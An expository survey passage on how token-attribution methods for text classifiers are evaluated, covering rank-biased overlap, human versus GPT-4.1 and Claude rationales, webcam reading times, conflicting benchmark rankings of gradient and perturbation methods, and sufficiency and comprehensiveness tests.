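A ranked list orders only the most important words. One person who lists "superb", "moving" and "save", from most to least important, determines the order of 24 of the 45 word pairs in the invented review, as many as the vote shares of three people do.

Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, used such lists to evaluate their attribution method, DMDIntel. It tracks a language model's internal state from token to token, breaks the changes into a few main patterns, and scores each token by how strongly it contributes to them. For the reference, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 listed up to 20 tokens that mattered most to the label, starting with the most influential. It was instructed to leave out stop words and to stop early if fewer tokens mattered. As a check, two experienced annotators ranked the tokens of 100 texts from each of three datasets (Amazon reviews, HateXplain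 and Reddit posts labeled as fake or not).

#### Rank-biased overlap

Two such lists can differ in length and share only some of their words, so Kendall's τ does not apply directly. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed rank-biased overlap (RBO) for this situation. At each depth d, the agreement A(d) is the number of items that both lists have in their top d, divided by d. RBO is a weighted average of these agreements that gives more weight to the top:

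RBO = (1 − p) × Σ pᵈ⁻¹ × A(d),

where the sum runs over all depths from 1 to infinity. The parameter p, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights fall. It corresponds to a reader who continues to the next item with probability p, and therefore looks at 1/(1 − p) items on average. Joshi and colleagues used p = 0.95, which means 20 items.

Real lists end at some depth k. The usual solution is to assume that the agreement at that depth continues forever:

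extrapolated RBO = (1 − p) × Σ pᵈ⁻¹ × A(d) + pᵏ × A(k),

where the sum now stops at k. Suppose a person's list for the invented review is "superb, moving, save". Method A's top three are "superb, save, moving", so its agreements are 1, ½ and 1, and its RBO is 0.98. Method B's are "moving, superb, film", with agreements of 0, 1 and ⅔, and its RBO is 0.65.

With short lists and a high p, word order hardly affects the result. In the example, the extrapolated part has 86% of the weight and depends only on whether the two lists contain the same three words. For one fake headline, about the Kardashians and a women's magazine, GPT-4.1 listed nine words, every distinct word in the headline except common ones such as "they" and "of". The reversed list would have an RBO of 0.75 with the original. With p = 0.8, the value would be 0.29, so an evaluator who cares about order in short lists should choose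 a much lower p.

#### How well people and GPT-4.1 agreed

The table shows the RBO values that Joshi and colleagues report.

| Texts | Between the two annotators | Between people and GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Positive reviews | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Hateful posts | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Fake posts | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Joshi and colleagues describe the annotators' agreement as very good, but the agreement score for fake posts was only 0.61. Two lists of the same words in opposite order would score 0.75, so the annotators must often have listed different words. On reviews and fake posts, GPT-4.1 agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other.

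The gap is larger for hateful posts, which Joshi and colleagues attribute to the subjectivity of hate speech. Subjectivity should also lower agreement between the two annotators, but they agreed about as much on hateful posts as on fake ones. A more likely explanation is that GPT-4.1 selects somewhat different words than people do in hateful posts. Comparing its selections with HateXplain's own human annotations would test this directly.

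#### Where the lists stop

Even a good list leaves most tokens unordered. One negative review has 33 tokens, and GPT-4.1 listed eight: "hated", "trash", "hassle", "not", "small", "threw", "worth" and "returning". The word "not" occurs twice in the review, and the list does not show which one GPT-4.1 meant. A mask of these eight tokens would order 200 of the 528 token pairs. Ranking the eight orders another 28 pairs and leaves the other 300 tied. GPT-4.1 also could not list stop words, so their absence does not mean it judged them unimportant.

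RBO's lower and upper bounds show this uncertainty. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) explains that the lower bound assumes the unseen parts of two lists have nothing in common, and the upper bound assumes they match as well as possible. For two identical eight-word lists and p = 0.95, the bounds are 0.61 and 1. The extrapolated value is 1, but more than a third of it comes from assuming that the lists would have continued to agree.

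Short lists also make attribution methods' scores hard to interpret. In the main results, every method's RBO with GPT-4.1's lists was between 0.20 and 0.44, far below the agreement between people. For reviews, Joshi and colleagues compared each method's top 20 tokens with lists that seem to average about eight words. If they continued the calculation to depth 20, as their formula suggests, even a perfect ranking would score only about 0.67, because nothing is left to match after the eighth word. The two annotators reached 0.72 on positive reviews, so either their lists were longer than eight words or the calculation stopped before depth 20. Corsi and Urbano's method for lists of unequal length avoids this limit by extrapolating the agreement from the point where the shorter list ends.

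DMDIntel's results also depend on the measure. Joshi and colleagues compared it with Integrated Gradients, SHAP and a variant of DMDIntel that uses principal component analysis to find its patterns. DMDIntel had the highest or joint-highest recall of GPT-4.1's words in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the highest RBO in only seven.

### Reading times

Eye tracking gives a number for every word without manual annotation. In *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) used webcam recordings of people reading short texts to answer a question. The recordings covered 126 participants for English, 51 for Spanish and 19 for German. The researchers divided each participant's time on each word by their total time on the text, then averaged these shares over participants.

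The reading times only roughly indicated where the answer was. The average AUROC ranged from 59% to 73%, depending on the language and on how Brandl and colleagues filtered the data. An AUROC of 60% means that a word from the marked answer was read longer than a word outside it in only three of five pairs. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the output back through the network, scored 67% to 96%, so it located the marked answers better than the reading times did.

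Reading times were more useful for comparing methods. Brandl and colleagues ranked five attribution methods by their agreement with reading times, and again by their agreement with the marked answers. The two rankings correlated significantly, between 0.52 and 0.97, in nine of 12 combinations of model and language. However, attention weights from a network's first layer tended to rank higher by reading times than by the marked answers, so an evaluator who used only reading times might choose a different method.

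People also spend time on words for reasons other than importance. Kafle and Huenerfauth cite earlier eye-tracking research showing that readers often skip short or predictable words. Brandl and colleagues found that people who spent longer on a text were more likely to answer incorrectly, so more reading time can also indicate difficulty. Brandl and colleagues also suspect that participants stopped reading once they had found the answer, so later words would get little reading time regardless of their relevance.

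The webcam recordings are noisy. Even with the same laptop and lighting, the software's measured accuracy ranged from 11% to 70%, averaging 20% for people with glasses and 54% for people without. Brandl and colleagues conclude that webcam data cannot yet fully replace good human annotations, but can help when collecting annotations isn't feasible.

### References written by language models

Language models can annotate thousands of texts in any format, so they are an obvious way to avoid the cost of human annotation. But if an attribution method agrees with their annotations, this may show only that it picks the words another model would pick.

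#### Training labels with human checks

Mihaila needed rationales to train ExpNet on SST-2 and CoLA, which had none, and used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write them. Mihaila first compared four language models' annotations with the human ones in HateXplain, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most reliable. Mihaila then used 30 human-annotated examples per dataset to develop the instructions, choosing from seven versions. Finally, Claude annotated the training texts, and Mihaila kept only those for which it also predicted the correct label. API costs limited the SST-2 training set to about 6,000 texts.

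On the SST-2 seed examples, the best instructions reached an F1 of 0.66 pooled over all tokens (micro) and 0.69 as an average (macro). Precision was 0.58 and recall was 0.77, so people had not marked about two in five of the words that Claude marked. These figures may be slightly too high, since the instructions were the best of seven.

For CoLA, the corresponding F1 on 30 examples was 0.88. Claude's training rationales were still several times longer than the human ones in the test set, so the high score evidently did not guarantee that Claude would mark the rest of the data as people would.

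Testing on human annotations is the right precaution, but the paper gives two different accounts of how they were made. According to the main text, two people annotated the test sets independently. According to the appendix, they verified rationales that a language model had generated, for 195 SST-2 texts and 51 CoLA texts. People who check a suggested answer tend to accept reasonable suggestions, so the second procedure would make the annotations more like Claude's choices and give ExpNet, which learned from Claude's labels, a further advantage.

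#### Language models as judges of attribution

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) use scores from language models as the reference. Their method, ESCI, estimates which sentences of a prompt influenced a given sentence of the response. To test it, they asked five language models, including GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to score the importance of each prompt sentence.

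One argument for asking large language models rather than people is that open-ended text generation has no gold-standard attributions, and human annotations for simpler tasks often reflect people's assumptions rather than how the model works. The argument also holds that large language models generate text in the same way as the model under study, so they should be competent judges of what influenced its output.

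The second reason is sound, but it applies to language models too. Like a human annotator, a model that reads a prompt and a response sees only the text, not the computation that produced the response. Rezaee and colleagues themselves criticize prompting a model to explain its own output as circular, because the explanation relies on the process that needs checking. Asking a different model avoids the circularity, but its answers are then not connected to the model under study.

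The five references also disagreed with one another. Rezaee and colleagues measured how often one model's top-scored sentence was among another model's top two. On conversational questions, Gemma's top sentence was in Llama's top two 83% of the time, but in GPT-4o-Mini's top two 49% of the time. The three smaller open-weight models (Gemma, Llama and Mistral) generally agreed more with one another than with the two commercial models. ESCI's result ranged from 64% to 75%, depending on the reference.

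A second dataset gives a rough external check of the language models' scores. Each prompt is a list of separate facts about a person, and the response is a short biography, so simple text matching can usually identify the fact behind a sentence. Gemini's top choice agreed with text matching 62% of the time, and Gemma's only 25% of the time. These percentages may understate the models' accuracy, because text matching misses paraphrases and the models often spread their scores over several facts, but they are still low for a reference on such an easy task.

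Rezaee and colleagues also gave Llama only the sentences it had scored as important, and then only the remaining ones, to see which better preserved its original output. The chosen sentences did better on a test of logical entailment, where they also clearly beat a random choice. However, the remaining sentences did better on a measure of sentence similarity, and Llama's choices were hardly better than random. Using the same model to generate the output and score the sentences therefore does not guarantee a good reference.

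Newer models may match human annotations more closely than GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but closer agreement with people would not show why another model made its predictions. Evaluators who use a language model's labels can at least test whether the choice of annotator affects their conclusions. For example, they could score every attribution method against the human-ranked lists from the DMDIntel study and against GPT-4.1's lists for the same texts, then check whether the same method scores highest on both.

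## How benchmark design changes which method looks best

Two comparisons of attribution methods for text classifiers reached opposite conclusions about gradient methods. Atanasova and colleagues found that these methods agreed best with human annotations. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, judged them unreliable and recommended SHAP and a form of occlusion, both of which change the input and observe the model's output. Most of this conflict comes from the reference each study used to judge the methods, since only Atanasova and colleagues used human annotations. But even when studies share a reference, other design choices can reverse the ranking of methods.

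### Two studies with opposite recommendations

Atanasova and colleagues used three datasets: e-SNLI, Movie Reviews and Tweet Sentiment Extraction (TSE), a set of tweets in which people marked about half of the words. On each dataset they trained BERT, a convolutional network (CNN) and a recurrent network (LSTM), five times each from different random starting points. They computed attributions for the gold label and used MAP to measure how well these agreed with the human masks. The table gives their results for BERT. "L2" and "mean" are the two ways of combining a token's embedding values into one score.

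| Method | e-SNLI | Movie Reviews | TSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient (L2) | 0.624 | 0.193 | 0.774 |
| Guided backpropagation (L2) | 0.615 | 0.189 | 0.726 |
| Absolute gradient (mean) | 0.614 | 0.187 | 0.725 |
| Occlusion | 0.537 | 0.091 | 0.710 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.511 | 0.168 | 0.716 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 0.127 | 0.745 |
| Input × gradient (mean) | 0.356 | 0.118 | 0.620 |
| Guided backpropagation (mean) | 0.340 | 0.109 | 0.589 |
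| Random scores | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.573 |

A gradient method scored highest in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and network. The exception was the CNN on Movie Reviews, where LIME scored 0.125 and the best gradient method scored 0.121. Scores there varied by 0.003 to 0.005 between training runs, so LIME's lead is weak evidence that it is the better method for that combination.

The gradient methods do well partly because of the L2 norm, which combines each token's values into one score. With the mean instead, input × gradient drops from first place to below occlusion, Shapley value sampling and LIME on both e-SNLI and TSE. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging hundreds of values smooths out the differences between tokens. They base their conclusion that gradient methods work best on an average of five properties, including agreement with human masks, faithfulness and how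 well the scores predict the model's confidence. On that average, LIME came first for BERT on e-SNLI, although its agreement with the human masks was far below that of the best gradient methods.

Attanasio and colleagues trained BERT to detect misogyny in English and Italian tweets. Their datasets had no human rationales, so they examined individual sentences and judged whether the attribution scores were plausible. They also deleted one token at a time and recorded how much the predicted probability of misogyny changed. The table, calculated from their published scores, covers the five sentences in which the model predicted misogyny. It shows where each method ranked the token whose deletion lowered that probability most. SOC (sampling and occlusion) is the form of occlusion they recommend.

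| Sentence | Most influential token | Drop in probability | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | SOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a smart woman" | "woman" | 0.48 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Insult aimed at a boy | Second half of a slur | 0.36 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Abusive tweet | A slur | 0.13 | 1 | 4 (tied) | 1 | 1 |
| "Ann is in the kitchen" | "Ann" | 0.40 | 1 | 3 | 1 (tied) | 1 |
| Vulgar Italian remark | Final word | 0.23 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

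The plain gradient and SOC ranked this token first every time, while SHAP once ranked it second and once tied it with another word. SHAP would therefore not have beaten the plain gradient on a rank-based measure in these sentences. The gradient's scores counted against it because they were all positive and fairly even. In "You are a smart woman", the gradient gave "woman" 0.27 and "smart" 0.25, whereas SHAP gave them 0.78 and −0.03.

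A longer version of the Italian remark began with a vulgar interjection, and deleting the first word raised the probability of misogyny by 0.95. SHAP and SOC gave this word strongly negative scores, but the gradient gave it a positive one. A reader needs the negative sign to understand why the classifier missed the misogyny, but getting the sign right would not raise a method's AP against a mask.

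### Which differences explain the conflict

The two studies differ in nearly every design choice.

| Choice | Atanasova and colleagues | Attanasio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Words marked by annotators | The researchers' own expectations |
| Measure | MAP over whole test sets | Inspection of signed scores in selected sentences |
| Label explained | Gold label | Misogynous, even if wrong |
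| Gradient methods | Absolute gradient, input × gradient, guided backpropagation | Gradient, Integrated Gradients |
| Other methods | LIME, occlusion, Shapley value sampling | SHAP, SOC |
| Models | Three kinds of network, five runs each | BERT |

The most important difference between the two studies is probably the reference. In "You are a smart woman", the researchers expected a good explanation to reveal the model's bias against the word "woman". An annotator explaining why the sentence is *not* misogynous might mark "smart" or nothing. The same attribution scores could look excellent in one study and poor in the other.

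A later experiment by several of the same researchers supports this. Attanasio and colleagues demonstrated their software package *ferret* on ten hateful posts from HateXplain, using the human rationales as the reference. The gradient agreed best with the rationales, followed by SHAP, while SHAP did best on most faithfulness tests. So gradients can also come first in hate speech detection when annotators supply the reference. But ten posts are very few. For random token rankings of texts like the invented review, the standard deviation of mean AP over ten texts is about 0.06, larger than many of the gaps between methods in the BERT table.

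The choice of label makes much less difference. In Zaman and Belinkov's study, the best gradient methods outperformed occlusion and Shapley value sampling by a wide margin, whether the attributions explained the model's prediction or its error on the gold label.

The choice of gradient method could also contribute. Integrated Gradients did worst in the misogyny examples, and Atanasova and colleagues did not test it. In Zaman and Belinkov's study, Integrated Gradients came close to the absolute gradient when it used the L2 norm, but fell far behind when it used the mean, which keeps the sign. The scores in the misogyny study were also signed. An evaluator who concludes that Integrated Gradients is worse than the plain gradient may be comparing signed scores with unsigned ones.

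### The same dataset in two studies

Zaman and Belinkov tested the same nine method variants as Atanasova and colleagues, and both studies used BERT on e-SNLI and scored the methods with MAP. This allows a rare check on whether a ranking of methods can be reproduced. Of the 36 pairs of variants, 28 are in the same order in both studies, five are reversed and three are tied in at least one study.

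The only methods that switch places between the two studies are neighbors near the top or bottom of the ranking. In both studies, the gradient methods that use absolute values or the L2 norm rank highest, followed by occlusion, then Shapley value sampling, and finally LIME and the signed gradient methods. First place changed from input × gradient, which led the absolute gradient by 0.010 in the earlier study, to the absolute gradient, which led by 0.002 in the later one.

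Repeating the training would not have revealed how fragile that lead was. In the earlier study, the two methods' scores varied by only 0.003 to 0.004 between runs. If the variation is independent, the standard error of the difference between two five-run means is about 0.002, so a lead of 0.010 looks secure. But this calculation covers only random variation in training, not the other ways two research groups' models and code can differ.

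Zaman and Belinkov also compared methods without human annotations. They gave a multilingual model the same sentence pair in English and in Bulgarian, German, Spanish or French, matched the translated words, and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of attribution scores. They reasoned that a faithful method should give similar scores to words with the same meaning. Input × gradient with the L2 norm reached an average correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.57 for the absolute gradient, although the two methods had agreed with human annotations almost equally well. The correlation also varied by language. Averaged over all methods, it was 0.36 to 0.41 for these four languages but only 0.14 for Thai.

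### Differences that come from the model

A benchmark score reflects both the attribution method and the model it explains. On e-SNLI, the LSTM classified slightly better than the CNN (F1 of 0.793 against 0.768), but its best MAP was much lower (0.511 against 0.600). Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's internal representations may align less with human rationales. They also link better classification to better agreement with those rationales, because BERT did best on both. On TSE, however, the CNN's attributions reached a MAP of 0.816 and BERT's only 0.774, although BERT was the best classifier.

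They also applied each method to networks with random weights and no training. The results for the LSTM on Movie Reviews are striking.

| Method | Trained LSTM | Untrained LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient (L2) | 0.110 | 0.107 |
| Guided backpropagation (L2) | 0.109 | 0.107 |
| Absolute gradient (mean) | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| LIME | 0.089 | 0.081 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.086 | 0.084 |
| Occlusion | 0.086 | 0.083 |

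The gradient methods win by about the same margin whether or not the network has learned anything, so their advantage here must come mostly from the network's structure. Gradients in a recurrent network may be larger near the ends of a text, where reviewers often give their verdict. The trained LSTM also classified these long reviews poorly, with an F1 of 0.567, so there was little learned behavior for the methods to explain.

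On e-SNLI, the absolute gradient of an untrained BERT had a MAP of 0.255, below the 0.297 of random scores, and training raised it to 0.614. An untrained LSTM already reached 0.411, more than halfway from the random score to the trained LSTM's score. An untrained network is therefore a useful second baseline, because it shows how much agreement with human annotations occurs without training.

The ranking of methods also changes with the type of text. With BERT, occlusion scores higher than Shapley value sampling on e-SNLI (0.537 against 0.511) but much lower on Movie Reviews (0.091 against 0.168). Occlusion hides one word at a time, and a long review usually contains enough other evidence to keep the output the same. Shapley value sampling also measures a word's effect when many other words are missing, so it can still detect redundant evidence.

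### Comparing scores across datasets

Raw scores in the BERT table are highest on TSE, the tweet dataset, but the chance level is also highest there. After the same correction for chance as in the ERASER example, input × gradient with the L2 norm scores 0.47 on both TSE and e-SNLI. Its score on Movie Reviews is still low, at 0.12.

This correction does not change the order of methods on a single dataset, but it can change an average over datasets. It also shows when no method in a group has learned anything measurable against the reference.

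### A reference made by an attribution method

Human rationales are scarce outside English, so Zaman and Belinkov generated a multilingual reference called e-XNLI. They used the absolute gradient to score the words in English sentence pairs, marked the words that scored above a threshold that had worked well on e-SNLI, and copied the marks to the matching words in 14 other languages.

The e-XNLI reference favors the absolute gradient, the method that produced it. The absolute gradient's MAP is 1.0 in English by construction, and between 0.54 and 0.93 in the other languages. Another method would score lower for finding a relevant word that the gradient had missed.

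Annotators checked 30 examples in each of four languages and corrected the marks. The F1 between the automatic and corrected marks ranged from 0.68 for Arabic to 0.85 for Russian. The marks seem reasonable by this measure, but people who edit existing marks may leave doubtful ones in place. Zaman and Belinkov also recommend caution. The dataset could help test whether a method behaves similarly across languages, but it is a poor basis for choosing between the absolute gradient and other methods.

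Some evaluations don't use highlighted words. Zaman and Belinkov mention Ding and Koehn (2021), who used lexical agreement instead. Such evaluations test specific relationships between words, so a method that does well on them may not do well on a film review.

### Words, pairs and phrases

Attribution methods usually score single tokens, but some tasks depend on relationships between tokens. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared three kinds of explanation for BERT and BART, another language model:

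- A token explanation scores each token.
- A token-pair explanation scores pairs with one token from each part of the input, such as the claim and the evidence in FEVER.
- A span-pair explanation scores pairs of phrases, again one from each part.

They built each kind from Shapley values, attention and Integrated Gradients. For the Shapley version of token pairs, they measured how much each token matters when the other is present and averaged the two values. To get span pairs, they treated the token-pair scores as links in a network and grouped strongly linked tokens with a clustering algorithm. Neighboring tokens within a group formed the spans, and each span pair's score was the average of its token-pair scores.

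Three span pairs contain many more tokens than three single tokens, so Sun and colleagues counted the distinct tokens in the top span pairs for each text and took the same number from the other explanations. They then compared these tokens with human annotations for 3,865 SNLI texts and 3,206 FEVER texts. The table shows the difference between each AP score and that of a random selection, in percentage points.

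| Data and model | Explanation | Shapley | Attention | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, BERT | Tokens | −0.8 | +1.3 | −5.6 |
| SNLI, BERT | Token pairs | −0.1 | +4.6 | −1.8 |
| SNLI, BERT | Span pairs | −1.3 | +1.3 | −0.4 |
| SNLI, BART | Tokens | −7.6 | +0.4 | −2.9 |
| SNLI, BART | Token pairs | +9.6 | +0.6 | +10.7 |
| SNLI, BART | Span pairs | +10.1 | +6.2 | +12.7 |
| FEVER, BERT | Tokens | −5.0 | −6.2 | −2.0 |
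| FEVER, BERT | Token pairs | +1.0 | +1.4 | +4.6 |
| FEVER, BERT | Span pairs | −0.6 | +1.2 | +4.7 |
| FEVER, BART | Tokens | −1.5 | −8.8 | −3.4 |
| FEVER, BART | Token pairs | −1.1 | −4.7 | +2.9 |
| FEVER, BART | Span pairs | −0.7 | −4.2 | +0.7 |

Token explanations scored below the random selection in 10 of 12 cases, compared with four for token pairs and five for span pairs. The large gains all came from BART on SNLI.

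The kind of explanation also changes which method looks best. For BART on SNLI, attention scores highest with single tokens and lowest with token pairs. However, the pair versions are partly different algorithms. The one listed under Integrated Gradients works on attention links rather than token embeddings, so its success is not evidence for ordinary Integrated Gradients.

#### Why single tokens scored so low

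The token reference for FEVER favors pairs. FEVER had no separate token annotations, so Sun and colleagues took the tokens from human annotations of related words and phrases. The reference may therefore include a token because it corresponds to something in the other part of the text, even if that token would not be a strong reason by itself.

Random selections also scored 61% to 77%, whereas random scores in Atanasova and colleagues' study had a MAP of only 0.297 on e-SNLI, which uses the same sentence pairs. Either the reference covers most of the text or AP was calculated differently. Either way, the scores are not comparable with those of earlier studies and leave little room between chance and a perfect result.

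In the invented review, the reference would have this effect if the annotator marked the whole phrases "A superb cast" and "a moving script" instead of only "superb" and "moving".

| Reference | Method A | Method B | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "superb", "moving" | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| "A superb cast", "a moving script" | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

Method B's lead shrinks from 0.17 to 0.05, and both methods end up close to chance. Both score lower because they rank the two articles last, although few people would call an article a reason for a positive label. An explanation that always selects whole phrases would avoid this penalty.

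Kamp and colleagues found in 2024 that two gradient methods often selected different words of the same noun phrase, one the noun and the other the article. The method that selects the noun scores higher if annotators mark only the noun, but the two methods tie if annotators mark the whole phrase. An evaluator can test for this effect by scoring each method both by word and by phrase and comparing the rankings.

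#### Pairing the right words

Sun and colleagues also measured whether explanations matched the pairs people had marked, which is harder than finding the individual tokens. For BERT on SNLI, attention-based span pairs scored 78% on tokens but 57% on pairs. On the pair measure, span pairs beat random pairs in 11 of 12 cases, and token pairs did so in nine. These results are better evidence for pair-based explanations than the token scores are, because the human annotations and the explanations are both pairs. Single-token explanations cannot be scored this way.

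### Newer comparisons on language models

The comparisons above mostly test explanations of BERT and older networks, so their rankings are now mainly of historical interest. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints the study of tokens and pairs unchanged and also includes a newer comparison of four explanation methods on five language models and four datasets.

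In this comparison, a language model answers a question given one or two passages, which may contradict what it learned in training. For instance, a passage might support "Accra" when the model would normally answer "Havana". If the model answers "Accra", the evaluator knows that it used the passage, and a good explanation should give "Accra" in the passage a high score. When two passages conflict, the evaluator can also tell from the answer which one the model used.

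Gradient methods did poorly on this test. MechLight, a new method that Sun and colleagues built from the attention heads that carry information from the passages, did best in most cases. Its developers ran the test, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. The test also uses the model's own answer as the reference rather than human annotations, so the result does not contradict the earlier finding that gradient methods agree well with people.

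All the methods were sensitive to the position of the relevant text and the length of the passages. A benchmark that always put the decisive passage first could therefore favor a method that tends to score early text highly. Evaluators can prevent this by testing each pair of passages in both orders.

Recent comparisons with human rationales also differ in which method does best. In the 2026 study by Qureshi and colleagues, attention did best on HateXplain, while LIME did best on BullySent with a top-k cut-off.

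### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To compare how well two attribution methods agree with people, an evaluator should use both to explain the same label for the same texts and trained models. The evaluator should also handle word pieces, signs and embedding values the same way for both. If a method has several versions, as gradients do with the L2 norm and the mean, the evaluator should report all of them or choose one on separate data. Picking the best version on the test set would favor methods with more versions.

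An evaluator can isolate the effect of each design choice by changing one at a time. If the models and attribution scores stay the same, replacing a majority mask with each annotator's own marks shows the effect of the reference. Replacing AP with AUROC on the same masks shows the effect of the measure. The conflict between the gradient and perturbation studies is hard to resolve because they differ in so many choices at once.

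Every table should include random scores and, where possible, scores from an untrained network. It should also give an interval for the *difference* between two methods, since both explain the same texts and difficult texts tend to lower both scores. A simple way to calculate one is the bootstrap:

1. Draw texts at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original set.
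2. Draw training runs in the same way.
3. Calculate the difference between the two methods' mean scores on this sample.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Five training runs give only a rough estimate of the variation between runs, but ignoring that variation would make the interval too narrow. Even a correct interval applies only to the chosen dataset, reference and type of model, so the evaluator should also report how often the order of the methods stays the same when these change. The table shows this for four pairs of methods across the nine combinations of dataset and network in Atanasova and colleagues' results. Input × gradient is the L2 version.

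| Comparison | First method ahead | Second method ahead | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient and occlusion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Input × gradient and LIME | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Absolute gradient and input × gradient | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Occlusion and Shapley value sampling | 3 | 5 | 1 |

For these networks and datasets, there is good evidence that input × gradient agrees with people better than occlusion does, although one of its nine leads is only 0.003. Neither of the two gradient methods is clearly better than the other, and a study with a single dataset and network could have ranked either one first.

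## Whether agreement with people shows what the model used

Atanasova and colleagues found that input × gradient matched the words people marked better than occlusion did. This makes it the better explanation of a model's behavior only if the model relied on those words. Researchers test what a model relied on by removing words from its input or by training it on data with a planted cue.

### Correct labels for unexpected reasons

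Suppose the classifier relies on "script" in the invented review. The benchmark then gives an accurate explanation a lower score than an inaccurate one. A method that correctly ranks "script" first, followed by "superb" and "moving", has an AP of 0.58 against the majority mask, while a method that wrongly ranks "superb" and "moving" highest has an AP of 1.00.

In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe a model that behaves unexpectedly. They trained BERT on RACE, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages, and it answered 65.7% of the questions correctly. When they replaced every question with empty text, the model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases, and in most of these its confidence fell by less than 0.1.

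People would normally consider the question essential and mark words in it, but an accurate attribution method might give those words low scores. The experiment shows that the model often did not need the question. This does not prove that the model made no use of the question when it was present, but it is enough to make the human marks a doubtful reference for this model.

Ju and colleagues concede that agreement with people has some meaning. Gradient and erasure methods learn nothing from human annotations, so any resemblance between their scores and human marks must come from the model. However, it can come from the network's structure rather than from anything the network has learned, as with the untrained LSTM in Atanasova and colleagues' study. A low score is also ambiguous, because the method may have misidentified what the model used, or the model may have used different words from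 the ones people marked.

### Plausibility as a goal

One reply is that plausibility matters in its own right, because people have to understand and use explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, object to pursuing plausibility because a person who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was correct. If the decision was wrong, a persuasive explanation can make a model's bias look like an innocent mistake.

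One example is a film review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." In an imagined system, one part selects words and a second part classifies the review from those words alone. The first part has learned to imitate human rationales and to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. It decides on a negative label because of "Iran" but selects "disappointed", which a person would accept as a reason. The selected word agrees well with human annotations, but it hides the fact that "Iran" led to the label.

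Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, argue that plausibility is a reasonable goal if researchers change the model instead of the explainer. They train a classifier to give the correct label a high score when it sees only the words people marked, and a low score when it sees random words from the same text. They then use unmodified LIME and SHAP to explain the new model.

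Resck and colleagues tested three models on three datasets, with LIME as the explainer. Agreement with people rose in all nine combinations, by 0.4 to 7.0 points of AUPRC on a scale of 0 to 100. Accuracy rose in five and fell in four, by up to 9.35 points. For DistilBERT on HateXplain, AUPRC rose by 1.1 points and accuracy fell by 0.8. They picked these models by hand from plots of test results, so the smallest gains may be partly due to chance.

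They also measured faithfulness by removing words. For DistilBERT on HateXplain, the top-scoring words alone preserved the prediction much better than before the new training (by 0.25 in probability), while removing them had slightly less effect (by 0.03). The first result is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it looks, because the new training had accustomed the classifier to short fragments of text.

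The reply is sound for someone who can retrain the model. But a benchmark usually compares several attribution methods on one finished model. Choosing the method that agrees best with people then changes the explanation but not the model, which is what worries Jacovi and Goldberg.

### Testing human rationales on a model

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also have versions that measure a model's response instead of a person's. Let p(ŷ|x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted label ŷ on the full text x. Carton and colleagues define

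sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(ŷ|x) − p(ŷ|marked words only))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(ŷ|x) − p(ŷ|text without the marked words))

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. ERASER's sufficiency is instead the plain difference between the first two probabilities, so lower is better. Evaluators usually apply these tests to the top-scoring words from an attribution method, but Carton and colleagues applied them to human rationales.

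To make scores comparable between models, they also recorded the probability of the same label for an empty input. The difference in probability between the full text and the empty input is normally the most a rationale can account for. They rescaled sufficiency so that an empty rationale scores 0, and divided comprehensiveness by this difference.

The table shows the test results for the majority mask of the invented review, using two invented classifiers. Both classifiers give the positive label a probability of 0.95 on the full text and 0.50 on an empty text.

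| Classifier relies on | Marked words only | Without marked words | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Normalized sufficiency | Normalized comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb", "moving" | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| "script" | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The mask is the same in both rows, so the differences come entirely from the classifiers. The normalized sufficiency of 0.11 shows that the marked words preserved the second classifier's prediction only slightly better than an empty text did, even though the plain sufficiency was 0.60.

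#### Results on six datasets

Carton and colleagues tested the human rationales from WikiAttack, SST, Movie Reviews, MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI on logistic regression, random forest, LSTM and RoBERTa models. RoBERTa was the most accurate on every dataset, but in five of the six datasets, human rationales had lower sufficiency for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests.

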